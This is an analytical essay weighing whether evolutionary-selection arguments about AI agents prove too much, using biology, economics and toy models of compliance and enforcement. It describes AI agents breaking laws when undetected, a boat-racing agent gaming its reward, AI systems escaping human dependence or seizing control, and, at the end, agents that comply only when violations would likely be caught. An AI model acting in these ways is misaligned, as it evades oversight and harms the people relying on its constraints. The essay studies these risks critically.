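# Whether evolutionary arguments about AI populations prove too much

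## The evolutionary argument and what it means to prove too much

Evolutionary arguments about artificial intelligence apply the theory of natural selection to populations of AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues tasks over many steps with little supervision. For example, it might plan and run an advertising campaign and report to a person only at the end. Proponents expect that many such agents will exist, that they will differ, and that people will copy the ones that bring results. They conclude that competition will favour agents with weaker constraints, and that over time agents will become less honest and less likely to obey the law.

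According to the parity objection, the evolutionary argument proves too much. Its premises also hold for companies, states and cells, so it should predict lawless companies, states without treaties and bodies overrun by cancer. Yet companies compete for customers, and most of them obey most laws. States arm against each other but have still signed treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Any dividing cell in an animal's body could in principle outgrow its neighbours, but most bodies hold together for most of a lifetime.

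### Lewontin's three conditions

Darwin wrote about plants and animals, but the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's reasoning to three conditions that many other things can meet. Individuals in a population differ (variation), they survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in these respects (heredity). Lewontin wrote that the population will evolve as long as all three conditions hold.

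Lewontin's plainest example is a flask of broth with two strains of bacteria and more food than either can use. Suppose one strain divides every twenty minutes and the other every thirty, and each begins with a single cell. After three hours the faster strain has 512 cells and the slower one 64, so the faster strain makes up almost nine tenths of the cells. Neither has harmed the other or taken its food. Lewontin used the case to show that selection needs only a difference in rates of reproduction, not a struggle over scarce resources.

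His requirement for heredity was just as loose. Inheritance can be genetic or cultural, as long as later members of the population resemble those they derive from. This generality lets people apply the scheme to companies that imitate successful rivals, or to software. Lewontin himself applied it to the cells of a body, and described a tumour as a cell type that reproduces faster than its neighbours and crowds them out.

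A population can meet the conditions for natural selection without changing. Philosophy-of-biology treatments read the conditions as a conditional statement (if a population has these features, it will change), but the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* gives a counterexample. In it, a population has two large and two small organisms. The large ones leave more offspring, and offspring mostly resemble their parents, but one large parent has a small offspring. The next generation again has two of each size because inheritance offset the effect of selection.

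The same chapter sets out the simplest mathematical model of selection, known as the replicator dynamics. Let *p* be the share of the population that belongs to type A, and let W_A and W_B be the average number of copies that each member of type A and type B leaves. If copying is exact, the share of A in the next round is

p′ = p·W_A / (p·W_A + (1 − p)·W_B).

Now suppose A agents keep some constraint, B agents have dropped it, and 99 per cent of the population starts in A. If each B agent leaves 10 per cent more copies per round than each A agent, the B agents are in the majority after 49 rounds. With an advantage of 1 per cent, they need 462. If a penalty for dropping the constraint makes W_B smaller than W_A, the B agents' share falls from the start. Lewontin's conditions establish that a population will tend to change, but the direction depends on which W is larger, and the conditions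 don't specify that.

A more general formula, the Price equation, also makes room for imperfect inheritance. It splits the change in the average of any trait Z into two parts:

ΔZ̄ = Cov(Z, W) + E_W(ΔZ).

W is an individual's number of descendants relative to the average, and the covariance measures whether individuals with more of the trait Z leave more descendants. The other term measures how far descendants differ from their own ancestors in that trait, with more weight on ancestors that left many descendants. For AI agents, Z can be the strength of an agent's constraint. If less constrained agents spread faster, the covariance is negative, but the average constraint can still hold steady if developers restore in each new version the constraint that selection removed from the last one.

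### Hendrycks's version of the argument

The best-known statement of the evolutionary argument comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues in effect from four premises:

1. AI agents will vary.
2. Later agents will resemble earlier ones.
3. Some agents will spread faster than others.
4. Selection among them tends to favour selfish behaviour.

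He concludes from these that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, and that their selfishness could cause people to lose control over their own future.

The premises about variation, resemblance and spread are Lewontin's conditions, and Hendrycks supports them easily. Users will give agents different goals and rules, and the agents will plan differently. Developers build new systems by adapting old ones, and even a system trained from scratch reuses designs, data and training environments that worked before. For spread, he points to web browsers, where a design can leave descendants without being alive. Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, and Microsoft's successor to it runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

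The contentious part of the argument concerns selfishness. Hendrycks's central example is about side-constraints, which are limits an agent must respect while pursuing its goal. One company gives its agent the rule "never break the law". A less scrupulous company gives its agent the rule "don't get caught breaking the law", or lets it risk breaking the law whenever the fine would be smaller than the profit. The second company's agent has all the law-abiding agent's options and a few more. It may rarely use the extra ones, but when an offence is profitable and undetectable, only the second agent gains. Hendrycks therefore argues that agents with weaker side-constraints will generally do better and that companies will copy them.

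Giving an agent more options cannot make its best option worse. Concluding that the agent will also be fitter requires two assumptions. The agent must judge well when it will get away with an offence, since an agent that misjudges may do worse with more options. Other parties must also treat the two agents alike. If a bank could tell which rule an agent followed, it might refuse to deal with the one that merely avoids being caught, and that agent would then lose more than it gained from its extra options. Hendrycks presents the argument within a story he labels speculative, so it shows how selection pressure could work but doesn't measure its strength.

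Hendrycks also cites the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The deep-learning systems that displaced such programs perform better across more tasks, but their workings are much harder to understand. This is a fair example of developers giving up a desirable property for performance. However, the property they gave up was transparency, a feature of the technique. The example doesn't show competition making AI less obedient to the law, because such obedience was never a property of Deep Blue.

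In this argument, "selfish" describes behaviour and implies nothing about motives. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant and take in the fluke. Hendrycks counts this as selfish because it spreads the fluke's genetic information at another's expense, even though the fluke intends no harm. An AI system that automates a task and leaves a worker jobless is also selfish in his sense, whether or not it has a concept of a worker. The same is true of a system that helps other AI systems generously but doesn't help people at all, because he treats helping one's own kind as a way of spreading shared information.

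A definition this wide makes the premise about selfishness easier to accept but also weaker. It is close to true by definition that whatever spreads by selection will tend to have traits that help it spread. But an agent that customers copy because it never lies is also spreading its own information very effectively, so it counts as selfish too. Hendrycks accepts in an appendix that selfishness can work through cooperation as well as competition, and that the prospect of punishment can make a selfish party cooperate. He needs a further claim, that the selfish traits that win among AI agents will be the ones that hurt people. For this he relies on a separate argument that the things that usually sustain cooperation would fail between AI systems and humans.

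He also acknowledges that Lewontin's conditions, once met, guarantee selection but don't settle how intense it will be. He expects intense pressure if the agents adapt quickly, if there are many varied ones, and if economic or international competition is fierce, and he calls high pressure "plausible". Unprecedented coordination between companies and states could weaken it. The step from "selection will occur" to "selection may be a dominant force in AI development" therefore depends on a forecast about these circumstances, which a reader can reject while accepting all of Lewontin's conditions.

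In his magazine essay *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), Hendrycks concedes that most businesses follow laws. He adds that when stealing trade secrets or deceiving regulators is very lucrative and hard to detect, a business that does it will most likely outperform its more principled competitors. Both claims may well be true, but the concession leads to the parity objection. If businesses that cheat outperform others, and successful businesses grow and are imitated, we need to explain why most businesses still follow laws.

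### What it means to prove too much

An argument proves too much when the same steps would also establish something known to be false. The Slate Star Codex post *Proving Too Much* (2013) gives the example of someone who says you can't be an atheist because nobody can disprove the existence of God. By that reasoning, you can't disbelieve in Bigfoot either, since nobody can disprove his existence. The comparison shows that the lack of a disproof isn't enough to rule out atheism, but it doesn't settle whether God exists.

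In *On Proving Too Much*, Mizrahi says that philosophers have written surprisingly little about the objection that an argument proves too much, and he separates three things a critic might mean by it. One of his examples is the monk Gaunilo's reply to Anselm. Anselm had argued that God, as the greatest conceivable being, must exist because existing is greater than not existing. Gaunilo answered that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. A critic who finds that result absurd can infer that a premise is false, if they think the form of the argument is valid, or that the form is invalid, if they accept the premises. On the third, milder reading, the premises give the conclusion some support but do not settle it, because equally good premises support something implausible.

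The mild reading fits the evolutionary argument best. Hendrycks writes that selection "tends" to produce selfishness and that selfish agents are "likely", so a few law-abiding companies cannot refute his claim. They can show that variation, copying and competition don't determine the outcome by themselves, and that predicting it requires more information. A critic could also make the stronger objection that the premise about selfishness is false as a general claim about competitors.

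The parallel argument starts from the premises that companies vary, that this year's companies resemble last year's because they keep their routines and copy successful rivals, and that some grow faster than others. Selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, so the most influential companies will have dropped any rule that costs them profit, including the rule against breaking the law. Most people would reject that conclusion as stated, although it is plainly true that some companies break some laws when they expect to get away with it.

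Critics had already used comparisons with human organisations against other arguments about AI risk. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) cited the track record of corporations as a reason to doubt an argument that begins from AI systems having goals and does not appeal to selection. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, objected that governments are the most powerful human organisations and make the better comparison. The same dispute can arise over the parity objection, since a critic who picks relatively harmless competitors can more easily make the evolutionary argument look absurd.

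A defender has two ways to answer. One is to find a difference between AI agents and the competitors that keep their constraints, which must affect either a premise or the step from the premises to the conclusion. Running on computer chips is not a relevant difference, because Lewontin's conditions do not mention materials. It would be highly relevant if nobody could punish AI agents, since punishment changes which variant is fitter. Below a table of ten things that evolve, Hendrycks notes that car designs are not agents, political parties cannot exist without humans, and most organisms do not compete closely with people. These differences explain why an evolving thing might be harmless to humanity, but they do not explain when a constraint survives competition, and his own table lists fairness as a trait that helps legal systems survive.

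The defender's other option is to accept the unwelcome conclusion that companies, states and bodies do lose their constraints under enough pressure. The defender can cite tax fraud, broken treaties and cancer as examples, and add that we notice the survivors more than the losses. The dispute is then about degree, and the defender has to say how fast constraints erode elsewhere and why AI agents would fare as badly or worse.

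If neither answer works, the parity objection shows that the evolutionary argument fails, but not that its conclusion is false. AI agents could still lose their constraints without selection, because of flawed training or because a malicious user removed them.

### What makes a constraint costly

A costly constraint is a limit on behaviour that makes whoever follows it give up some competitive gain, at least in the short run. For a courier firm, a rule against speeding is a costly constraint because the firm makes fewer deliveries, while a rule against losing parcels involves no such loss. Only costly constraints can test the evolutionary argument, because selection does not favour dropping a rule that carries no competitive disadvantage.

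Some constraints that put their bearer at a disadvantage are imposed from outside. Drivers keep to the speed limit as long as police catch and fine speeders often enough that they lose more than they gain by speeding. Under an imposed constraint, the bearer has reason to comply only when a violation would probably be detected. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that changed how its engines ran during government emissions tests, so that the cars met the standard when tested but polluted more in regular use.

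Other constraints are built in. A sterile worker ant cannot have offspring, so other ants don't need to stop her. For AI systems, Hendrycks describes an "artificial conscience", a separate module that assesses an agent's possible actions and eliminates the morally unacceptable ones before the agent can choose them. Such a constraint works even when no one is watching. But if someone makes a copy without the module and that copy does better, the constraint can disappear from the population without any agent having broken it.

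Still other constraints persist because they benefit those who follow them. A grocer who gives honest weight loses a little on each sale but gains more later by keeping customers who would otherwise go elsewhere, provided that customers come back or talk to each other. Selection favours the constraint in this case, so the evolutionary argument gives no reason to expect it to disappear as long as customers can reward honesty.

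Agents that follow a rule for different reasons can look identical from the outside. An agent that files accurate invoices for a year may do so because auditors check them, because its training left it unable to do otherwise, or because accurate invoices bring repeat business, and the invoices alone won't show which. Constraints can also erode without open lawbreaking, either because a smaller share of the population keeps them or because they weaken in the agents that still do. For example, if a company replaces its agent's rule "never break the law" with "don't get caught", the agent still obeys the law on most days.

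On one view, the evolutionary argument proves too much because it shows only that variation, copying and competition create pressure against constraints, and whether the constraints survive depends on facts it leaves out. Defenders reply that companies, states and cells keep their constraints because they have protections that AI agents would lack. Others deny that the selection is natural, since people choose which AI agents to copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to mate.

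## The view that the argument proves too much

Nobody seems to have published the parity objection in full as a reply to the evolutionary argument about AI, so this version is a reconstruction. The closest published argument is a section of Grace's essay that applies the general case for AI risk to corporations. Corporations pursue goals. Nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals that society would want, and one that sought only revenue might prosper for years before it did blatant harm. If those steps show that AI will probably be a catastrophe, they show the same of corporations. Grace accepts that the rewritten argument identifies real problems with corporations, but people do not generally regard those problems as a threat to human survival. She expects the reply that corporations consist of people who can restrain them, or that they are not smart or coherent enough to destroy the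 world. She answers that the argument about AI must then mention these differences, since its conclusion depends on them.

Companies, states and cells also meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection, so anyone who argues from selection that AI agents in particular will lose their constraints has to add some further fact about AI agents and give evidence for it. Without that evidence, the argument gives no better reason to expect lawless AI agents than to expect lawless companies.

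### The direction of selection

The Price equation, with its first term for selection and its second for imperfect copying, helps to identify which further facts matter:

ΔZ̄ = Cov(Z, W) + E_W(ΔZ).

Z is 1 for an agent that keeps the constraint and 0 for an agent that has dropped it. The average, Z̄, is then the share of agents that keep the constraint, and ΔZ̄ is the change in that share over one generation, meaning one round of copying.

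With only two types, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(W_A − W_B), where p is the share of agents that keep the constraint, and W_A and W_B are now the fitness of compliant agents and of violators, each relative to the population's average. Selection is therefore weak when almost all agents are alike. Suppose agents with the constraint leave 98 copies for every 100 that the others leave. If 99 per cent of agents keep the constraint, the covariance is about −0.0002, so their share falls by about 0.02 percentage points in a generation. In an evenly split population, the same difference in fitness lowers the share by half a percentage point.

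The remaining term, E_W(ΔZ), is zero if copying is exact. It is negative if copies sometimes lose the constraint, perhaps because a user deletes a rule, and positive if developers restore it. In the example, developers would cancel the effect of selection by restoring the constraint in just under 2 per cent of the violators' copies each generation. Lewontin's conditions do not determine the sign of either term.

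### Cowen's request for a model

In an April 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion by verbal argument. He pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and asked why Hendrycks hadn't built one. Cowen thought it fair to ask this of someone who, by his account, put the probability of doom above 80 per cent. He was also unimpressed by Hendrycks's examples about incentives, which included a dog that pushed children into the Seine to rescue them and a story about cobras in India that Cowen thought was probably false.

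Cowen wanted any model to include two assumptions. The first was that AI systems will evolve to please people, at least for a while, because people will copy and recommend the systems that please them, as they already did in preferring GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He asked whether everyone really wants to hire ruthless employees, and said that he did not. The second assumption concerned contracts between a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it and whose effort the principal cannot fully observe. Economists study how to write such contracts so that the agent gains by working well. Cowen suggested that people could use them with AI systems too, and that a system indifferent to risk might then do everything its principal wanted, while one that disliked risk would shirk to some extent. If AI systems shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, which would also be a form of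 selection.

Both assumptions protect the person who chooses the agent or pays for its work, but protect everyone else less. An agent that makes money for its owner by breaking the law undetected may please the owner, and a contract that pays for results will reward it. Cowen accepted that some users might choose ruthlessness. He thought the outcome might still be a tolerably decentralised and cooperative system, and that Hendrycks had to show why it wouldn't be.

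### A model with two types of agent

Even in a very simple model, the outcome depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose again that 99 per cent of agents keep a constraint that reduces fitness by 2 per cent, and that copying is exact. There are 99 compliant agents to each violator, and every generation multiplies that ratio by 0.98. The two types are equal in number when 99 × 0.98ⁿ = 1, which gives n = ln 99 / −ln 0.98, or about 227 generations. After another 227, only about 1 per cent of agents still keep the constraint.

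How long this takes depends on the length of a generation. If companies replace their routines once a decade, 227 generations last about 2,270 years. If people replace AI agents with modified copies once a week, the same number takes 4.4 years. Hendrycks writes that the number of generations matters, not absolute time, and that several generations of AI systems could fit into a few minutes. At one generation a minute, the violators would draw level in less than four hours.

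These comparisons assume that the constraint puts those who obey it at a 2 per cent disadvantage per generation, however short the generation is, which may not be true. A company has ten years to profit from cheating, while an agent replaced after a week has only that week. If violators gain 2 per cent per decade regardless of how often anyone copies them, shorter generations make no difference and the constraint still takes 2,270 years to lose its majority. Fast copying speeds up erosion only if agents have enough chances to gain by cheating in each short generation, and the people or software copying them have enough information to tell which ones gained.

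Enforcement can make selection favour the constraint. Suppose violating the constraint raises an agent's fitness by 0.02, but an authority that detects the violation imposes a penalty of 0.5, so the agent loses about half its copies. If the chance of detection is d, the violator's expected advantage is 0.02 − 0.5d. This is negative once d exceeds 4 per cent, and selection then favours the constraint. The threshold is the gain divided by the penalty, so with a penalty of 0.1 the authority would have to detect more than 20 per cent of violations.

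Enforcement of this kind doesn't eliminate violators if new ones keep appearing. Suppose that in each generation 0.1 per cent of the compliant agents' copies lose the constraint by accident or through tampering. At 8 per cent detection, violators have a disadvantage of 0.02, and their share settles at 0.001/0.02, or 5 per cent, where selection removes them as fast as they arise. This share depends heavily on the detection rate.

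| Chance of detection per generation | Violator's net advantage | Long-run share of violators |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | +0.005 | 100% |
| 5% | −0.005 | 20% |
| 6% | −0.010 | 10% |
| 8% | −0.020 | 5% |
| 12% | −0.040 | 2.5% |

The outcome can also depend on how many violators a population starts with, even when the agents, penalties and inspectors are the same. Suppose the authority detects 8 per cent of violations but has the staff to punish at most six agents in every thousand per generation. A population that starts with few violators will still settle at 5 per cent violators. But if violators ever exceed 10 per cent, the authority can no longer remove them as fast as new ones appear, and they eventually replace everyone else.

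All the numbers in this model are invented, and nobody has measured the corresponding quantities for AI agents at large. A more realistic model would also let penalties vary and let agents learn. Still, every case meets Lewontin's conditions, and the outcomes range from near-universal compliance to none.

### Alexander's case that competition erodes values

Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, is the best-known argument that competition does strip constraints from companies and states. Alexander took the name Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. In the essay, Moloch stands for competition that makes everybody give up something they value and leaves nobody better placed than before.

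The excerpts in *Notes From Moloch*, on the blog Moontower Meta, contain the general principle. When a competition offers a chance to do better by sacrificing another value, those who take it prosper, and the others must copy them or lose out. In the end everyone has about the same relative position as before, but the value is gone. The blog adds an example from American schools, which moved the start of the school year from late August to early August to give pupils more time to prepare for standardised tests. Once every school has done this, none has an advantage and the children have lost part of their summer.

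Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long, critical reply, goes through Alexander's examples one at a time. The most precise example is a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each of which could earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's profit by $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm has one, each earns $700. If one owner then disconnects his filter, he earns $999 and the rest earn $699. However many others have disconnected theirs, an owner who does the same saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own waste. Once more than 300 farms pollute, even the polluters earn less than the $700 they earned when every farm used a filter, but each would still lose money by reconnecting its filter.

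The lake is a clear case of a costly constraint that competition would destroy, but a fine could preserve it. If inspectors caught a polluter one month in ten, a fine of more than $2,990 would make the filter worth its cost. Alexander asks in his essay why the world has not already sunk to bare subsistence. He answers that excess resources, physical limitations, utility maximisation and coordination limit the erosion of such constraints.

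When resources are plentiful, competitors can have art, leisure and scruples that do nothing for their success. Physical limitations are cases in which the cruellest policy isn't the most profitable. A slave owner who worked people to exhaustion got less labour from them, so profit alone set some limit on how hard he drove them. Alexander uses "utility maximisation" to mean that companies win partly by giving customers what they value, and politicians by giving voters what they value. This protects only the values of people whose purchases or votes count. If coffee growers clear the habitat of a rare bird, and neither the coffee's drinkers nor its pickers mind, the market does not protect the bird. Coordination covers governments, guilds, religions, professional codes and friendships, all of which can change people's incentives.

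The two-type model can represent each of these restraints. Plentiful resources weaken selection, because a competitor with a small handicap survives anyway. Physical limitations and customers' wishes can make the constrained type the fitter one. Coordination adds a penalty for violations. Alexander calls coordination the one good reason for erosion to stop and the first three bad reasons, but the institutions that coordinate people also compete with each other and can fall into the same traps. His essay is pessimistic because he expects these restraints to weaken. That is a forecast about circumstances, and it doesn't follow from competition alone.

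Nintil thinks he is too pessimistic even about the present. The harshest results follow only if people are entirely selfish and competition is perfect, and Nintil argues that assuming people are 95 per cent selfish instead of 100 is enough to change many of them. People usually deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation worthwhile. Companies have to satisfy workers and shareholders as well as customers, and they operate under property law. These are good objections to the claim that competition must destroy every value it can. They are less reassuring about AI agents, which may have no regard for others unless their developers succeed in giving them some.

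The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with the remedy. His Overcoming Bias post *Earth: A Status Report*, a response to Alexander's essay, argues that competition at the largest scales has so far been the only robust cure for systems that rot, and that global governance might rot too. If he is right, an authority strong enough to stop erosion everywhere would also remove the competition that replaces bad authorities.

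In *Studies On Slack* (Slate Star Codex, 2020), Alexander later gave his own account of when restraint survives. He asks why evolution has produced ways to suppress cancer but hasn't stopped foxes from breeding until they run out of rabbits and starve. He answers that a body has shared rules for its cells and ways to punish those that break them, and that bodies with better rules leave more offspring. Companies and states have something similar in policies and laws. Foxes have no shared rules, so a fox that limits its litters leaves fewer descendants than its neighbours.

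He also describes an experiment in which selection among groups failed to produce restraint. Scientists divided insects into groups, killed off any group that grew too large and gave better conditions to those that stayed small. They hoped to breed insects that had fewer young. Instead, the insects evolved to eat each other's young, which kept the groups small enough to be rewarded without requiring any insect to limit its own offspring.

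### Forgotten constraints and slow erosion

A list of lasting constraints leaves out the ones that competition destroyed. Suppose companies kept 100 costly constraints in 1900 and competition has since destroyed 90 of them. Someone who studies today's companies will find ten constraints intact and may not know that the other 90 existed. The later school start in Moontower Meta's example could be forgotten in the same way. If every school starts in early August, pupils will grow up thinking that date is normal, and few people will remember that competition eliminated the later one.

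This is a serious problem for anyone who claims that constraints usually survive even when they put those who follow them at a disadvantage. To support that claim, a historian would have to start with the list from 1900 and find out what happened to every item. The parity objection requires only a weaker claim. If variation, copying and competition were enough to destroy such constraints, the ten survivors would not exist, unless they just haven't been destroyed yet. The record can also understate how well constraints hold up. A company that went bankrupt because it cheated is no longer around to serve as an example of enforcement, and newspapers report a broken treaty more readily than one that everybody kept.

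The ten survivors may indeed abandon the constraint eventually. In the two-type model without enforcement, 93 per cent of the population still keeps the constraint after 100 generations. If a generation lasts a decade, compliance falls only from 99 per cent to 98.5 over 200 years, and an observer with good records of that period could easily take the population for a stable one. A company's long record of obedience is therefore compatible with slow erosion. To tell erosion from stability, researchers need the trend in compliance, not just its level at one moment.

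Slow erosion is a poor explanation for animal bodies, because they have kept their cells in check for hundreds of millions of years. It also doesn't fit well with cases where competitors could have loosened a constraint but didn't. Nintil cites research that found no race to the bottom in pollution or environmental certification, though it also cites some evidence of one in labour-market regulation. But where slowness does explain why a constraint has lasted, there is more reason to worry about AI. A constraint that companies would take two thousand years to lose could disappear within a few years among agents that gain as much from cheating in a week as a company does in a decade.

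### Constraints that pay for themselves

The strongest reply is that a constraint that survives can't have been a net disadvantage. If a company obeys the law because fines would exceed its profits from crime, then obedience is the profitable policy and selection favours it. Selection also favours a grocer's honest weights if they bring customers back. In the two-type model, no constraint that is a net disadvantage survives indefinitely if copying is exact. When a critic gives an example of a constraint that has survived, the defender can answer that its benefits must have offset its disadvantages, so it isn't evidence about constraints whose benefits don't.

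The defender is right that survival under strong selection is evidence of some compensating benefit. But by replying this way, the defender gives up the step that the critic was attacking. Hendrycks's point about extra options covers only what the stricter agent forgoes. Whether that agent is less fit also depends on the fines, lost customers and refusals to deal that less strict agents face. A defender who says that companies obey the law because they benefit from doing so has to explain why AI agents, or the people who deploy them, would not benefit too.

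A constraint can also disappear despite benefiting its bearer in the long run, if the benefit comes too late. The Slate Star Codex essay *Studies On Slack* describes an imaginary planet where a solar flare kills every unshielded animal once in an eon. A shield gives complete protection but raises an animal's energy needs by 1 per cent. Between flares, the unshielded animals outbreed the shielded ones until almost no shields remain, and the next flare kills nearly every animal. Shields would greatly benefit the species, but no animal gains from having one between flares. An AI agent's refusal to take a small risk of catastrophe could disappear in the same way, because it would put its owner at a disadvantage every week and the owner might never see the disaster it prevented. A rule against overcharging customers is more likely to survive, because customers check their bills and the owner would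 benefit from the rule sooner.

The parity objection therefore succeeds against anyone who infers the loss of constraints from Lewontin's conditions alone. Hendrycks also needs to show that AI agents gain more by dropping constraints than they lose through punishment and lost trust, and that developers won't restore the constraints as fast as selection removes them. But the objection can't show that AI agents will keep their constraints. If the chance of detection in the model falls from 8 per cent to 3, the population that settled at 5 per cent violators ends up consisting entirely of violators. The good behaviour of companies is reason for reassurance about AI agents only if people can detect and punish violations by agents about as reliably as violations by companies, and an agent that complies only when it would probably be caught could make that very difficult.

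## The view that AI agents lack the protections other competitors have

Natural selection has produced a good deal of restraint. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for members of their group that found no food that night. In some bacteria that live in chains, roughly one cell in ten kills itself, which supplies the others with nitrogen. Hendrycks gives both examples and accepts that they seem to count against his argument. He answers that cooperation depends on particular mechanisms, most of which would fail between AI systems and people. If he is right, defenders of the evolutionary argument have the relevant difference they need to answer the parity objection.

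Pointing to a mechanism that AI agents lack helps defend the evolutionary argument only if well-behaved competitors have that mechanism. If companies behave well without it, its absence can't explain why AI agents would behave worse.

### Reciprocity and reputation

Direct reciprocity means helping someone who will probably return the favour. The two parties have to meet again, and the returned favour has to be worth more than the help. If the helper gives up 1 unit and the returned favour is worth 3, the helper gains on average whenever the chance of a return is above one in three. Hendrycks notes that an instinct or a learned habit of helping selectively works just as well as calculating this.

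He expects direct reciprocity to make sense between people and AI systems of roughly human ability, but not once the AI systems are far more capable. If the most a person can offer in return is worth less than the help, helping that person is a loss even when the return is certain. He writes that people often cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens, because they have no strong reciprocal relationship with ravens. AI systems could still offer each other a lot, so he expects reciprocity to develop among them and leave people out.

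In indirect reciprocity, someone with a reputation for being helpful gets help from others, including people they have never helped. Hendrycks makes the same objection here, because a good reputation among people is only as valuable as the help they can give.

This would be a relevant difference, because companies depend on customers, workers and lenders who can go elsewhere. But it arises only once AI agents no longer need people, and Hendrycks's main example is set much earlier. The agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" works for a company that needs customers. As long as it does, reciprocity protects the constraints that customers notice, much as it does for companies now. His argument shows that AI agents could later lose this protection, but not that they lack it from the start.

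### Kinship, groups and moral reasoning

A gazelle that spots a lion could slip away quietly. Instead it shrieks, which warns the herd and draws the lion's attention to itself. Kin selection explains this by the genes that the gazelle shares with its relatives. According to a condition that biologists call Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping relatives spreads if

r·b > c,

where c is what the helper loses in expected offspring, b is what the relative gains, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so a warning that costs the caller 1 unit has to bring a sibling more than 2. Hendrycks's paper prints the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. Between a person and an AI system r is practically zero, and no benefit is large enough to make up for that. People are much more closely related to cows than to AI systems,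 he points out, and we wouldn't want AI systems to treat us as we treat cows. Copies of one AI system, however, are very closely related to each other, so kin selection could favour AI agents that help their own kind at people's expense.

Group selection is selection between whole groups. Darwin thought that a tribe whose members would sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. But such a group holds together only if no part of it would do better alone. Hendrycks expects AI systems to do better without people, so groups that included people would lose to groups that didn't. He adds that group selection can make groups crueller to each other, and cites chimpanzees, which often help members of their own troop but attack other troops without mercy.

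Neither mechanism separates AI agents from companies. A company isn't related to its customers, and a state isn't related to the states it signs treaties with, yet both keep some constraints that put them at a disadvantage. The example of cells is better for a defender of the evolutionary argument, because the cells of one body have almost the same genes. Kinship explains part of their restraint, and nothing similar connects an AI agent to the people it might harm. A critic should therefore rely more on the example of companies than on that of cells.

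Hendrycks also considers whether AI agents might reason their way to good behaviour. The philosopher Peter Singer has described how people gradually extended moral concern from their families and tribes to other nations and races, and more intelligent AI systems might go further. Hendrycks replies that relying on this requires three premises: moral claims are true or false in a way that reason can discover, the true ones are good for people when AI systems apply them, and AI systems that know them act on them. If each premise independently had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be about 34 per cent.

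He particularly doubts whether the true moral claims would be good for people. An AI system that aimed to maximise total pleasure might decide that people take up too much space and energy, and replace them with digital minds. One that followed Kant might never lie to people or kill them, but might not care whether their lives went well. John Rawls asked people to design a society without knowing what place they would have in it. People who try this rarely consider that they might be a cow, and AI systems might leave people out just as easily.

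Hendrycks is right that moral insight guarantees nothing, but hardly anyone thinks companies obey the law because they reason well about ethics. Their employees matter more, because a fraud usually takes several people to carry out, and some of them may refuse. If AI agents that do not refuse take over those jobs, the company loses a protection it never designed. This difference is a more serious problem for the parity objection than any failure of AI systems to discover moral truths.

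### The mechanisms that Hendrycks trusts more

Hendrycks is more hopeful about incentives, an artificial conscience and a coalition of AI systems, though he finds flaws in each. For AI systems, incentives mainly mean training objectives, which reward some behaviour and penalise the rest. He describes a boat-racing game in which researchers wanted an agent to race fast and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to go round in a circle, hitting the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but the objective selected for this behaviour because it scored more points than following the course.

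The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that the human conscience evolved because it steered people away from actions that could lead to punishment. An artificial conscience, which blocks unacceptable actions from within, would have to be robust enough that the agent could not disable it. It would also have to judge plans correctly, which is difficult if the information comes from an agent that is wrong about itself. Humans make such errors too, and Hendrycks cites a survey in which 94 per cent of academics said they were in the top half of their field. An agent that sincerely believed a dangerous plan to be safe could report its beliefs honestly and still mislead its overseers. Hendrycks therefore also wants tools that examine an AI system's internal workings.

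He calls his proposed coalition Leviathan, a name taken from Thomas Hobbes. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male eats first and mates with whichever females he chooses. Human groups often prevented this by uniting against anyone who tried to dominate them, and weapons helped because they let a weak person defeat a strong one. In the AI version, many AI systems with different goals would cooperate with each other and with people to restrain any system that tried to seize control.

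Such a coalition works only while no member is stronger than all the others together. If ten systems are equally powerful, nine can restrain one that defects, but if one controls 60 per cent of the computing power, the other nine can't stop it. The members might also unite against people. To prevent that, Hendrycks wants the coalition to keep depending on people, somewhat as algae depend on the coral they live in. The coral shelters the algae and takes as much as 90 per cent of the organic material they make. He admits that people may have little to offer advanced AI systems, and that selection would favour systems that escaped that dependence.

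Hendrycks accepts part of the parity objection by recommending these mechanisms. The outcome depends on whether people set up such incentives and institutions, if these can hold AI agents to their constraints. He claims that AI agents would lack these protections by default, but companies would also lack most of theirs without courts, inspectors or tax offices. A defender of the evolutionary argument needs to explain why such institutions would work less well on AI agents.

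### Conditional compliance

One possible reason is that AI agents may be very good at telling when nobody is checking. In the two-type model, an agent gained 0.02 from a violation and lost 0.5 if detected, and the chance of detection was the same everywhere. Suppose that 30 per cent of an agent's opportunities carry a 1 per cent chance of detection and the other 70 per cent carry an 11 per cent chance. The average is still 8 per cent, which was enough to make ordinary violators the less fit type. But an agent can now practise conditional compliance, keeping a constraint only when a violation would probably be detected.

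| When the agent violates the constraint | Calculation | Advantage over a compliant agent, per generation |
|---|---|---|
| At every opportunity | 0.02 − 0.5 × 0.08 | −2% |
| Only where detection is 11% | 0.7 × (0.02 − 0.055) | −2.45% |
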